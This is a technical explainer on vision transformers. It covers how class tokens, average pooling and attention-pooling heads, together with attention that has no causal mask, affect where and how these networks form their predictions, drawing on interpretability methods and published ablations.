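# How class tokens, pooling heads and bidirectional attention shape the circuits of vision transformers

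## Vision transformers, their three readouts and attention without a causal mask

A vision transformer, or ViT, is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes the vectors with the architecture that language models use for words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google Research introduced the design in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), aiming to change the text transformer as little as possible. The leading image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and so have a built-in bias towards local patterns. A ViT has almost no such bias and must learn nearly all spatial relations from data, which it does when given enough. After training on about 300 million labelled images, the largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes,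 about level with the best convolutional network. Many systems that combine pictures with text now also use vision transformers to extract image features.

A ViT outputs a couple of hundred vectors, one per patch, and the readout turns them into the single vector a classifier needs. Most descriptions of these models cover the readout only briefly, because it takes a few lines of code and has little effect on accuracy. It matters more for understanding how the network reaches its answer, because it determines which vectors the answer has to end up in.

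### From pixels to tokens

In ViT-B/16, for example, B stands for the "Base" size and 16 for the side of a patch in pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix $E$ to get a vector of length $D$, called a patch token. In the Base model $D$ also happens to be 768, while the Large model maps the same 768 numbers to 1,024.

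A patch token does not yet record where its patch lay in the image, so the network adds a learned position embedding to each token, one for every position in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 without position embeddings, then fitted a linear classifier to its features using five labelled images per ImageNet class. Accuracy was 61.4%, against 64.2% for the standard model, so treating the patches as an unordered set lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. Two-dimensional position embeddings did no better than one-dimensional ones that number the patches from 1 to 196. The one-dimensional embeddings still learn the grid during training, as patches that are close together or share a row or column end up with similar embeddings.

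Many ViTs, though not all, put one more vector at the front of the sequence. This is the class token, written [CLS] in papers. It corresponds to no part of the image and starts out identical for every picture. With it the input has 197 tokens:

$$z_0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE\,] + E_{\text{pos}}, \qquad N = 196$$

Twelve blocks follow. Each contains an attention layer (MSA, for multi-head self-attention), which moves information between tokens, and then an MLP, a small two-layer network that works on every token separately:

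$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the layer uses it. In both equations, the layer adds its output to the existing vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream of a token. Because the final vector is a sum, one can split it into the contributions of individual layers, or even parts of a layer, and see which of them pushed the output towards "cat". Several methods in later sections depend on this.

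Within a block, the MLP processes each token separately, so only attention can move information from one patch to another.

### Attention, and what a causal mask forbids

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 per block in ViT-B/16 and so 144 in the whole network. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, here of length $D_h = 64$. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key is a score for how relevant $j$ is to $i$. The value is the content that moves. The head's output for token $i$ is a weighted average of values:

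$$o_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. When $A_{ij}$ is large, researchers say token $i$ attends to token $j$, or reads it. With 197 tokens, each head computes 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights per image. A final learned matrix combines the outputs of the 12 heads, and the result is added to the residual stream.

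In a language model that predicts the next word, the sum over $j$ stops at $i$. Otherwise the model could look up the word it is supposed to predict, and training would not teach it to predict. This restriction, called the causal mask, lets information move only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can draw on the entire text.

A standard ViT has no causal mask, so every token, whether a patch or the class token, can attend to every other token in every block. This is usually called bidirectional attention.

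CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, uses both arrangements. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–caption pairs, so that the two vectors of a true pair would be similar. They kept a causal mask in the text encoder so that they could later start from a pre-trained language model or add a language-modelling objective. The caption's vector therefore comes from the end-of-text token, the last in the sequence. In the ViT version of the image encoder, the class token comes first, which works only because this encoder has no causal mask. With one, the first token could attend only to itself, and its final vector would be the same for every image.

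Trained networks use this freedom instead of looking only at neighbours as a convolutional network does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance in the image between a patch and the patches it reads, weighted by attention. In the lowest layers, some heads already read from most of the image, while others read mainly from nearby patches. The distance grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads read from patches across the image.

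Some vision transformers use attention masks that, unlike a causal mask, do not put an image's patches in any order. *DINOv2* (2023), a model trained on images without labels, packs several crops into one sequence during training and masks attention between them, so the network processes each crop separately. A variant of Google's SigLIP 2 accepts images of different shapes and masks the padding tokens at the end of a sequence.

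Without a causal order among tokens, these networks are harder to analyze. In early 2024, Joseph pointed out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that a ViT has no equivalent of a language model's "time", and that it can be unclear which way information is flowing. If tokens 5 and 9 of a text come to share a fact that only one of them had at the start, the causal mask means it can only have moved from 5 to 9. Two image patches can exchange information in both directions in each of 12 blocks. The only remaining order is depth, since nothing in block 3 can depend on block 4.

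### Three ways to get one vector out

The original ViT takes the final vector of the class token, normalises it, and ignores the patch tokens:

$$y = \text{LN}(z_L^{0})$$

A small classifier then maps $y$ to class scores. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the class token from BERT, a text transformer from 2018, to stay close to the text architecture, and they did not argue that images need one.

Radford and colleagues made only minor changes to the vision transformer design for CLIP and kept the class token. As *DeCLIP* (2025) explains, CLIP's training objective raises the cosine similarity between the class token and the features of the matching text and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The CLIP paper also includes convolutional image encoders, which end in an attention layer whose query comes from the average of the image's features. The readout therefore depends on which CLIP encoder a study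 used.

In DINOv2 the class token has a narrower role. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. One loss trains the student's class token to match the teacher's class token on a different crop of the same image. For a second loss, some patches are hidden from the student but not the teacher, and the student's tokens at those positions are trained to match the teacher's. The patch tokens therefore have their own training target, unlike those in the original ViT and CLIP. In a shorter training run, leaving out the second loss lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 85.8% to 85.3%, but lowered the score for labelling every pixel of a scene from 47.1 to 44.2.

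Image classifiers built on DINOv2 often use the patch tokens as well as the class token. The released classifier, which is also on Hugging Face, concatenates the class token with the mean of the patch tokens and feeds the doubled vector to a linear layer. A larger version concatenates the class tokens of the last four blocks with the mean of the last block's patch tokens.

That mean, used by itself, is the second readout, average pooling, also called global average pooling or GAP:

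$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_L^{i}$$

(Normalisation is left out here.) Global average pooling needs no extra token or parameters, and convolutional networks such as ResNet had long used it before their final classifier. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got poor results when they first tried it, which they later traced to an unsuitable learning rate.

The label "average-pooled" also needs care, because it can refer either to a network trained with average pooling or to one that was given it after training. Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch32_siglip_gap_256.v2_webli* describes a SigLIP 2 image encoder whose original pooling head was replaced with a plain average. According to the card, the encoder is equivalent to the original, so its patch tokens were shaped by training with the head that was later removed.

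The third readout is the attention-pooling head, or MAP head. It performs one more round of attention after the last block, with a single query $q$ that training fixes once for all images:

$$o = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad y = o + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(o))$$

The keys and values come from the final patch tokens. In practice the pooling head uses several queries in parallel, like any attention layer. If $q$ were zero, every weight would be $1/N$ and $o$ would be a plain average of the values. Attention pooling can therefore imitate average pooling, but it can also weight some patches more than others. Like a class token, the query is a learned vector that belongs to no patch, but it is used only at the end, so no patch token attends to it.

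Hardware was the reason for adopting this head in large ViTs. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) wanted to train a model with two billion parameters on Google's TPU chips. With 14-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 image gives 256 patch tokens, and a class token makes 257. The chips pad the number of tokens to a multiple of 128, so the class token increases the padded length from 256 to 384, or by 50%. The team found that the class token, average pooling and attention pooling performed about equally well, and chose attention pooling as the most expressive option and the one that gave the most uniform architecture. Removing the class token from a ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels would have saved no space, since 196 and 197 tokens both pad to 256.

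SigLIP, Google's counterpart to CLIP, later used the same head. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced CLIP's training objective with one that classifies each image–text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept SigLIP's architecture so that users could swap in the new weights, and they state that it pools with a MAP head. Their default model cuts a 256-pixel image into 16-pixel patches, which fill its sequence length of 256 and leave no slot for a class token. The documentation for EasyDeL's reimplementation, *modeling siglip*, describes the same head, in which a learned probe pools the vision tokens and an MLP refines the result.

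SigLIP 2 has the same readout as SigLIP, but its patch tokens were also trained for other purposes. Tschannen and colleagues attached a text decoder to the patch tokens, before the pooling head, and trained it to write captions and locate the regions that captions describe. For the last fifth of training, they added a loss on masked patches much like DINOv2's. If the two models store information in different places, the shared pooling head cannot be the cause.

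This kind of confounding affects the whole subject. The class token came from text models, average pooling came from convolutional networks, and attention pooling was adopted to save memory. Nobody chose among them based on where computation would take place inside the network, and the well-known models that use them also differ in data, size and training objective. A difference between CLIP and SigLIP is therefore weak evidence about class tokens unless the comparison controls for those other factors.

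### Registers, probes, decoding and patching

Some recent models also add register tokens. A register token is a learned vector that joins the sequence like a class token and takes part in attention in every block, but the readout does not use it. It is meant to give the network somewhere to store intermediate results, so that it does not have to store them in patch tokens.

Researchers most often use a linear probe to find out what a token's vector contains. They freeze the network, collect its hidden vectors for many images, and train a linear classifier on them to predict, say, the class of the image. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network uses it.

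A probe also needs a readout, because someone has to choose which tokens it receives. DINOv2's evaluation tried 52 combinations of 13 learning rates, one or four output layers, and the class token with or without the patch mean, then reported the best accuracy. That accuracy measures how good the features are but doesn't show which tokens carried them. The research group EleutherAI proposed *attention probes* for language models. These probes use a small attention layer to combine the hidden vectors, instead of averaging them or taking the last token's, so they are in effect attention-pooling heads used for measurement.

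Patch decoding needs no extra training. It applies the model's own final classifier to a single patch token, as if that were the class token. Joseph did this with a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet. Most of the cat's patches came out as "cat" and the toilet's as "toilet", although the model had been trained only to predict one label per image from the class token. The method assumes that patch tokens encode information in the same way as the class token. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, so a nonsensical decoding may mean either that the patch contains nothing of interest or that it encodes information differently.

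Unlike probing and decoding, which only observe the model, activation patching intervenes in its computation. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. (The name has nothing to do with image patches.) Joseph replaced the output of attention head 4 in layer 11 at the class token's position, and the prediction flipped from tabby cat to Border collie. This shows that the vector there can control the output, which no probe can show. The result covers only one head on one example, and Joseph lists as an open problem whether the head does the same for other pictures with cats and dogs.

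### Where, how and by what circuits

We can use these tools to ask three questions about a vision transformer. The most basic is where the decision forms. The label "tabby cat" might form in the patches that show the cat, so that the readout only collects it, or it might form only when the class token or pooling head combines information from the patches. The depth at which it forms also matters, because a class token can gather evidence over 12 blocks, while a pooling head has one step.

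Patches could exchange information directly, through the class token, which all of them can read, or through a few patches that serve as storage. Joseph's list of open problems includes how local information spreads from the patches to the class token and, in the opposite direction, why patches in CLIP's upper layers hold information about the whole image.

The last question concerns circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers have traced several in language models. The best known involve induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. What would such a head attend to and copy in an image, where no patch comes after another?

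## What follows from the architecture alone

Some facts about a vision transformer are true for any weights, including the random weights it has before training. An experiment that finds one of these facts in a trained network has measured only the architecture, but the result is easy to mistake for something the network learned. For example, if a plot shows the class token's influence rising with depth, its first and last points would be the same for an untrained network.

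The readout is the simplest part to analyze. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) treats every readout, including sums and elementwise maxima, as a function of the vectors that leave the last block. The derivative with respect to a token's vector shows how much that token can still affect the answer and how strongly training acts on it at that point.

### The class token is empty at the start and is the answer at the end

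Before block 1, the class token is $x_{\text{class}}$ plus its position embedding, and both are the same for every image. Suppose we run a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck through ViT-B/16 and swap their class tokens at this point. Nothing changes, because the two vectors were equal. If we swap them after block 12 instead, the predictions swap, because the classifier receives only the class token. Swapping all the patch tokens before block 1 also swaps the predictions, but swapping them after block 12 has no effect.

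Influence must therefore pass from the patches to the class token somewhere in the 12 blocks. Training determines only where this happens, and whether it happens gradually or all at once. Writing the final class token as a sum makes this plain:

$$z_L^0 = x_{\text{class}} + E_{\text{pos}}^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Here $a_\ell$ is what the attention layer of block $\ell$ adds to the class token, and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds. The first two terms are constants. The MLP only transforms what the token already contains, so all information about the image must enter through the attention terms. Most of it could enter in block 3, or not until block 12.

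In block 1 the class token's query is a constant, so the token works just like an attention-pooling head applied to the raw patch embeddings. From block 2 onwards, the query can depend on the image.

The patches last influence the output in block 12, where the class token attends to keys and values computed from the patches' block 11 outputs. The patches' queries, attention outputs and MLP outputs in block 12 go unused. The final patch tokens therefore get no gradient, and training adjusts the block's query matrix and MLP only through the class token. Decoding patches from the final layer thus applies these weights to vectors they were never trained on.

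One could try to label every location in CLIP's convolutional encoder by giving each its own query in the final attention layer. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) report in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* that this fails, and they attribute the failure to CLIP's training, which used only the query made from averaged features.

Whether the final patch tokens receive zero gradient depends on the loss as well as the architecture. They do in the original ViT and CLIP, whose losses use only the class token. DINOv2 has a second loss that trains the final patch tokens directly, although they still cannot affect the final class token. The released DINOv2 classifier takes both the class token and the mean of the patch tokens as input, so the final patch tokens affect its prediction.

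The last attention layer supplies only one of the 24 image-dependent terms in the sum above, and the residual connection carries everything from the first 11 blocks around that layer. An attention map from block 12 can therefore be a good guide to the answer only if training makes the other terms unimportant. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, use the term "patch integration assumption" for the view that the class token is a weighted average of patches, with its attention weights showing which patches counted. This is true of the patches' part of one attention layer's output, up to the final matrix that combines the heads, but the layer's average also includes the class token's own value.

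A designer can also set the depth at which information moves from the patches to the class token, instead of leaving it to training. The architecture in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) processes only patches in its first stage, then inserts the class token. The second stage updates the class token but leaves the patch representations fixed, so the class token has to gather its information about the image in these last layers and cannot send any back to the patches.

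### Average pooling gives every patch an equal share

Let $h_i = \text{LN}(z_L^i)$ be the final vector of patch $i$, normalised separately from the others. The readout averages these vectors, and a linear classifier with weights $w_c$ and bias $b_c$ gives the score, or logit, for class $c$. A linear function of a mean is the mean of the linear function, so

$$w_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(w_c \cdot h_i + b_c\big)$$

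The term in brackets on the right is the logit we get by decoding patch $i$ alone, so the image's logit is exactly the mean of the patch logits, for any weights and any image. EasyDeL's image classifier built on SigLIP has this structure, since its code normalises every token, averages the results, and applies one linear layer.

With average pooling and no class token, the patch tokens are the only tokens at every depth, so the network doesn't move information from them into a separate token. The image's logit is the mean of the $N$ patch logits, so each patch has a weight of $1/N$. In a network with 196 patches, changing one patch's logit by 10 changes the image's logit by about 0.05.

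Training also acts equally on every patch at this point. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at $h_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c (p_c - t_c)\, w_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The index $i$ does not appear. For a photo of a cat on a lawn, the loss pushes the final vectors of the grass patches towards "cat" exactly as hard as those of the cat patches.

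The order of averaging and normalisation matters, however. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the network averages first, that standard deviation depends on all the patches together. For example, suppose two patches have the vectors $(3, -3)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and the classifier uses the first coordinate as its logit. Normalised separately, the vectors become $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so their logits are 1 and −1, with a mean of 0. Averaging first gives $(1, -1)$, which normalisation leaves unchanged, so the logit is 1.

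The larger vector determined the result because the model averaged the vectors before normalising them. In general, ignoring constants, normalising after the mean multiplies each patch's logit by $\sigma_i/\bar\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that patch's vector and $\bar\sigma$ is that of the averaged vector. A few patches with unusually large vectors can therefore dominate the readout, even though the code appears to take a plain average.

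Models that match images with captions also rescale the pooled vector. EasyDeL's code scales it to length 1 before comparing it with a caption. If the pooled vector is a plain average, this divides all caption scores for one image by the same number, so the averaged patch scores still determine how the captions rank. The divisor differs between images, so the averaged patch scores alone don't explain why one image scores higher than another.

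The image's logit is additive over tokens, not over regions of the picture. By the end of block 12, the token at a grass position may contain a lot of information about the cat, because it could attend to the cat's patches in all 12 blocks. A high "cat" logit at that token contributes to the image's logit, but it doesn't mean that the network misidentified the grass as part of the cat.

### Attention pooling makes the shares depend on the image

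An attention-pooling head also takes the patch tokens as its only input, so they keep their full influence until the head. Their keys also set the weights $\alpha_i$, which therefore change from image to image. A small change to patch $i$ affects the pooled vector $o$ of one head in two ways:

$$do = \alpha_i\,\big[\,dv_i + (v_i - o)\,ds_i\,\big]$$

The first term comes from the change in the patch's value. The second comes from the change in its score $s_i$, which alters the patch's weight and, because softmax weights sum to one, the weight of every other patch. Both terms have the factor $\alpha_i$, so a patch with almost no weight has almost no effect on the answer, and almost no gradient reaches it through that head.

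The pooling head's output is not a sum of separate patch contributions, even with the attention weights held fixed, because the MLP after the attention layer is nonlinear. Its output for a mixture of patches differs from the mixture of its outputs for each patch. Each attention head also gives each patch its own weight. Zhai and colleagues gave their pooling head as many attention heads as the other layers have, so in a Base-size model each patch would have 12 weights, one for each slice of its value vector.

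We can still decode one patch by giving the head a sequence that contains nothing else. The softmax of a single score is 1, whatever the score is. The query and key then drop out, leaving

$$u_i = W_O W_V h_i, \qquad e_i = u_i + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(u_i))$$

where $W_V$ is the head's value matrix and $W_O$ its output matrix. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, use this formula for SigLIP 2 and compare $e_i$ with the embedding of a caption to see how well each patch matches the text. Without the attention-pooling head, a SigLIP patch token has no defined relation to the text embeddings at all, so some such step is necessary.

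The vector $e_i$ is what the head would produce if every final patch token in the image were a copy of patch $i$, since the weights always sum to one. When a decoding goes wrong, the reason may be that the MLP was trained on mixtures of a couple of hundred patches, and the value of a single patch may lie far from any of them.

Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to whole regions in *TextRegion*. They stop the head's query from attending to patches outside a chosen object, and replace the keys with one averaged key so that the patches inside get equal weights. Keeping the original keys also worked well, but they did not compare the two versions thoroughly. If the region is a single patch, its weight is 1 in both versions, so both match Baniecki and colleagues' formula.

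The method descends from the work of Zhou and colleagues on CLIP. In the final attention layer of CLIP's convolutional encoder, a linear map $F$ follows the weighted sum and there is no MLP. Leaving aside the split into parallel heads,

$$F\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i v_i\Big) = \sum_i \alpha_i F(v_i)$$

so the image embedding is a weighted sum of vectors $F(v_i)$, one per location, and each can be compared with text directly. They threw away the queries and keys and kept the $F(v_i)$. The last block of CLIP's vision transformer also has a residual connection and an MLP, so there the equation describes only the attention layer's contribution. People use the shortcut anyway: *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes keeping only the value path of the last block as a widely adopted approach.

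### Ten object patches among 196

A small example shows how much the readout can matter. Suppose an image has 196 patches, and a cat covers ten of them. Each cat patch has a "cat" logit of 10 and every other patch has 0. Average pooling gives

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 186 \times 0}{196} = 0.51$$

A linear attention readout applies a linear classifier to an attention-weighted mean of the patch vectors, with no MLP. If each of the 10 cat patches has a weight of 0.08, their total weight is 0.8, and the other 186 patches share the remaining 0.2. The image's logit is then $10 \times 0.08 \times 10 = 8$.

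If there are 1,000 classes and all the other logits are 0, a logit of 0.51 gives "cat" a probability of about 0.2%, and a logit of 8 gives it about 75%. The higher logit doesn't require extreme attention scores. Each cat patch has about 74 times the weight of a background patch, but its score is only 4.3 higher, because $e^{4.3} \approx 74$.

*Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) uses this linear form in a small network that plays Doom. Few of the network's roughly 1,024 input tokens show an enemy, and the paper's stated reason for the choice is that a mean would dilute those tokens with empty space.

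Dilution alone need not destroy information. In the cat example, a classifier with weights 20 times larger would recover a logit of about 10 from the mean. But larger weights may not help when the background supports another class. If each of the 186 background patches has a logit of 1 for "lawn", the mean gives "lawn" 0.95 and "cat" 0.51. Scaling up the whole classifier multiplies both logits by the same factor, so "lawn" stays ahead. The attention readout gives "cat" 8 and "lawn" 0.2.

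In *ForeSay* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to put an object into a basket without knocking anything over. The planner compared features of the predicted scene with those of a goal image. An obstacle covered about 7 of the 256 patches. Averaging the distance over all patches led to 97 safe placements in 264 trials, and averaging only the eight largest patch distances raised this to 127. But a small network that mapped the plain mean of the predicted patch features to SigLIP's embedding space reached 168, and versions trained from two other random seeds reached 202 and 137. The mean evidently still contained useful information about the scene, and a trained nonlinear layer could extract it.

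In a vision transformer trained with average pooling, the blocks before the readout can also learn to compensate for the averaging. If only ten of the 196 patches contributed to an image logit of 8, each would need a logit of 157. Per-token normalisation limits the size of the patch vectors, so logits that high would require large classifier weights, which weight decay penalises. Zhai and colleagues found that very strong weight decay on the final layer improved accuracy when they adapted a model to a task with few examples. Earlier blocks can instead copy the "cat" information from the cat patches to the background patches. If all 196 patches then have a logit of 10, the image logit is also 10.

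Training with average pooling favors spreading evidence across patches before the readout much more than training with attention pooling does. If we train two networks that differ only in their readout and decode their final patch tokens, we should find the image's label on more of the background in the average-pooled one. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the mean, and evidence of 10 on each of 157 patches gives about the same mean as evidence of 157 on each of ten.

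The prediction is less clear for class tokens. Like a pooling head, a class token can put most of its weight on a few patches, so it should work well on cluttered images. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) tested this by varying the share of informative tokens in the input. Average pooling failed as the theory predicted and attention-based pooling remained robust, but the class token was about as sensitive to noise as average pooling. A class token's ability to select patches therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find a good selection.

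### Paths that a causal mask would close

The absence of a causal mask also has consequences, most clearly for a class token placed first in the sequence. As noted for CLIP, a causal mask would let that token attend only to itself, so its output at each block would be the same for every image, regardless of training.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2024) trained such a network in *Adapting LLaMA Decoder to Vision Transformer*, while rebuilding a ViT with parts of the language model LLaMA. With the mask added, ImageNet accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Moving the class token to the end of the sequence raised accuracy to 71.9% for the Tiny model and 80.6% for the Base model, compared with 74.5% and 81.7% just before they added the mask. So once the class token could attend to the patches, blocking half of the connections between patches lowered accuracy by only one to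 three points.

Without a mask, these paths are open:

| Path | Causal mask, class token first | Causal mask, class token last | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patch to later patch | open | open | open |
| Later patch to earlier patch | closed | closed | open |
| Patch to class token | closed | open | open |
| Class token to patch | open, but carries a constant | closed | open |
| Patch to class token to patch | closed | closed | open |
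| Patch to another patch and back | closed | closed | open |

A causal mask also makes a patch's role depend on its position in the sequence. *VidLaDA* (2026), which describes a video model without a causal mask, notes that in a causal sequence of $N$ tokens, $N - j + 1$ tokens can attend to token $j$, including itself. If 196 patches are ordered row by row, all 196 can attend to the top-left patch, but no other patch can attend to the bottom-right one.

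A hub is a token that receives information from all the others and sends information to all of them. A causal sequence cannot have one, because only the last token can attend to all the others, and none of them can attend to it. Without a causal mask, any token can be a hub, including the class token, a register token or an ordinary patch.

Unmasked attention also has no built-in information about which patches are neighbours. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (Candogan, Afzal et al., 2026) shows that it is permutation equivariant, meaning that shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the output vectors in the same way. In a standard ViT, all information about the relative positions of patches therefore has to come from the position embeddings. For example, a head that always attends to the patch on the left has to learn to do so from these embeddings.

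The path from the patches to the class token and back is the one most specific to this readout. It lets two distant patches share information through a single token, and it lets a provisional answer in the class token influence how the patch representations develop. In a 12-block ViT, this feedback can alter the prediction only in blocks 2 to 11, because the class token carries no information about the image when it enters block 1, and changes to the patches in block 12 come too late to affect the answer.

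Only measurement can show whether trained networks rely on this loop, and Wang and colleagues' experiments offer a first hint. With the class token at the end, it could read every patch but no patch could read it. In another variant, they left the class token at the front and lifted the mask for it alone, so it and the patches could read each other. Accuracy was 71.9% without the loop and 72.5% with it in the Tiny model, and 80.6% without it and 80.4% with it in the Base model.

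## The same network trained or probed with different readouts

Wang and colleagues measured how much a causal mask hurts performance by training one design with and without it. Researchers have run the same kind of experiment on the readout since the first vision transformer. They keep the data, blocks and training recipe fixed, change how the final tokens become one vector, and compare the results. Others freeze a trained network and fit a new readout on top. Both approaches avoid the confounding in a comparison of CLIP with SigLIP, although keeping everything else fixed is harder than it seems.

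### A tie that the learning rate hid

A fair comparison requires tuning each readout separately. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' first attempt at average pooling failed because of a poor learning rate, and once they corrected it, pooling worked about as well as the class token. But the two networks then differed in their training settings as well as their readouts. The comparison also depends on how the networks are scored. Zhai and colleagues found the three readouts about equally good when they used strong weight decay on the final layer and scored each network with a linear classifier trained on a few ImageNet images per class. The same weight decay lowered accuracy on the task the network was trained for.

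Parts of the network far from the readout can also affect which readout works better. In *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling*, Lee, Ham and Kim (2025) worked with DeiT-Tiny, a small ViT trained only on ImageNet. Replacing the class token with average pooling raised accuracy from 72.14% to 72.40%. Keeping the class token but supplying position embeddings again at every layer raised it to 72.94%. However, accuracy fell when they combined average pooling with the repeated position embeddings.

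They traced the conflict to the last normalisation. In deep layers, the repeated position embeddings increasingly cancel part of what the patch tokens contain. No position embedding is added after the last block, so the final normalisation has to remove the excess by itself. This matters less with a class token, because the classifier doesn't use the patch tokens. Supplying the position embedding once more at the final normalisation raised the average-pooled network from 73.17% to 73.51%. Someone who tested average pooling only in the original layer-wise design would have blamed the readout for a problem with the position embeddings.

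### Same accuracy, different patch tokens

Two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, examined the patch tokens. They trained ViTs with either a class token or average pooling, using the same settings except for a lower initial learning rate for average pooling. They then measured how closely each final patch token still matched its own square of the image.

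Their measure was centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Take $m$ images and one patch token, say the one in the top-left corner. Make an $m \times m$ table $K$ of the dot products between that token's vectors for every pair of images. Make a second table $L$ in the same way from the raw pixels of one input patch. After centering both tables,

$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab} L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} L_{ab}^2}}$$

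which is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is high when images with similar pixels at that position also have similar vectors for that token.

In the class-token ViT, a final-layer token from the interior of the image was most similar to the input patch at its own position, while tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. This match was much weaker in the average-pooled ViT. ResNet, which also ends in average pooling, showed weak localisation too. Part of the apparent difference between transformers and convolutional networks may therefore come from their readouts.

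Raghu and colleagues also trained a separate linear classifier on each patch token, using ten labelled images per ImageNet class, and averaged the accuracies. In the upper layers of the average-pooled ViT, single tokens did well, and at the last layer one token was about as accurate as all of them pooled. Single patch tokens from the class-token ViT did poorly. We would expect this if averaging encourages a network to spread its evidence over the whole image before the readout.

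The probe is the stronger evidence for that, because a fall in CKA doesn't show that a token has lost its local information. Suppose the table for a token is the sum of a local part, identical to $L$, and an unrelated global part three times as large. Its CKA with $L$ is then $1/\sqrt{1 + 3^2} \approx 0.32$ instead of 1, even if the local part is still intact and easy to extract. The probe has a weakness at the last block, where the output patch tokens of a class-token ViT receive no gradient, so training doesn't make them useful. But Raghu and colleagues describe poor accuracy in the higher layers generally, and the patch tokens that enter the last block do affect the answer.

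We can't tell from accuracy whether two networks use the same circuits. One might represent the label in nearly every patch token and the other in few patch tokens until a class token collects it, yet both could classify the same share of images correctly. Retraining also changes every weight, so these comparisons show what training tends to produce under each readout. We can't use them to find where the decision arises in a particular released model such as CLIP.

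### A class token that arrives late

The class token and the patch tokens pass through the same weight matrices. According to *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, these weights must therefore serve two conflicting purposes, guiding attention between patches and summarising the image for the classifier. The paper's team at Facebook AI tested this on DeiT-Small, a ViT with 12 blocks and 22 million parameters, by adding the class token at later and later blocks. They also trained versions of the paper's two-stage design, in which patch tokens never attend to the class token.

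| Design (12 blocks in total) | Can patches read the class token? | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class token from block 1 (standard) | yes | 79.9% |
| Class token from block 3, 5 or 9 | from then on | 80.0% |
| Class token from block 11 | from then on | 80.5% |
| Class token from block 12 | only in block 12 | 80.3% |
| 9 patch blocks, then 3 for the class token | never | 79.6% |
| 10 patch blocks, then 2 for the class token | never | 80.3% |
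| 11 patch blocks, then 1 for the class token | never | 80.6% |
| Average pooling, no class token | there is none | 80.3% |

The improvement from 79.9% to 80.5%, which the paper takes as support for its idea, could be partly due to chance. Two networks in the table can compute the same functions, but their accuracies are 80.3% and 80.6%. The first adds the class token only at block 12, where anything the patches read comes too late to affect the answer. The second has 11 patch blocks and one class-token block, which amounts to an attention-pooling head after block 11. Differences of 0.3 points can evidently come from details of training, and most of the gaps in the table are about that size.

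The table does show clearly that this network can go without a class token for its first ten or eleven blocks with no measurable drop in performance. The path from the class token back to the patches also seems unnecessary, at least for ImageNet accuracy.

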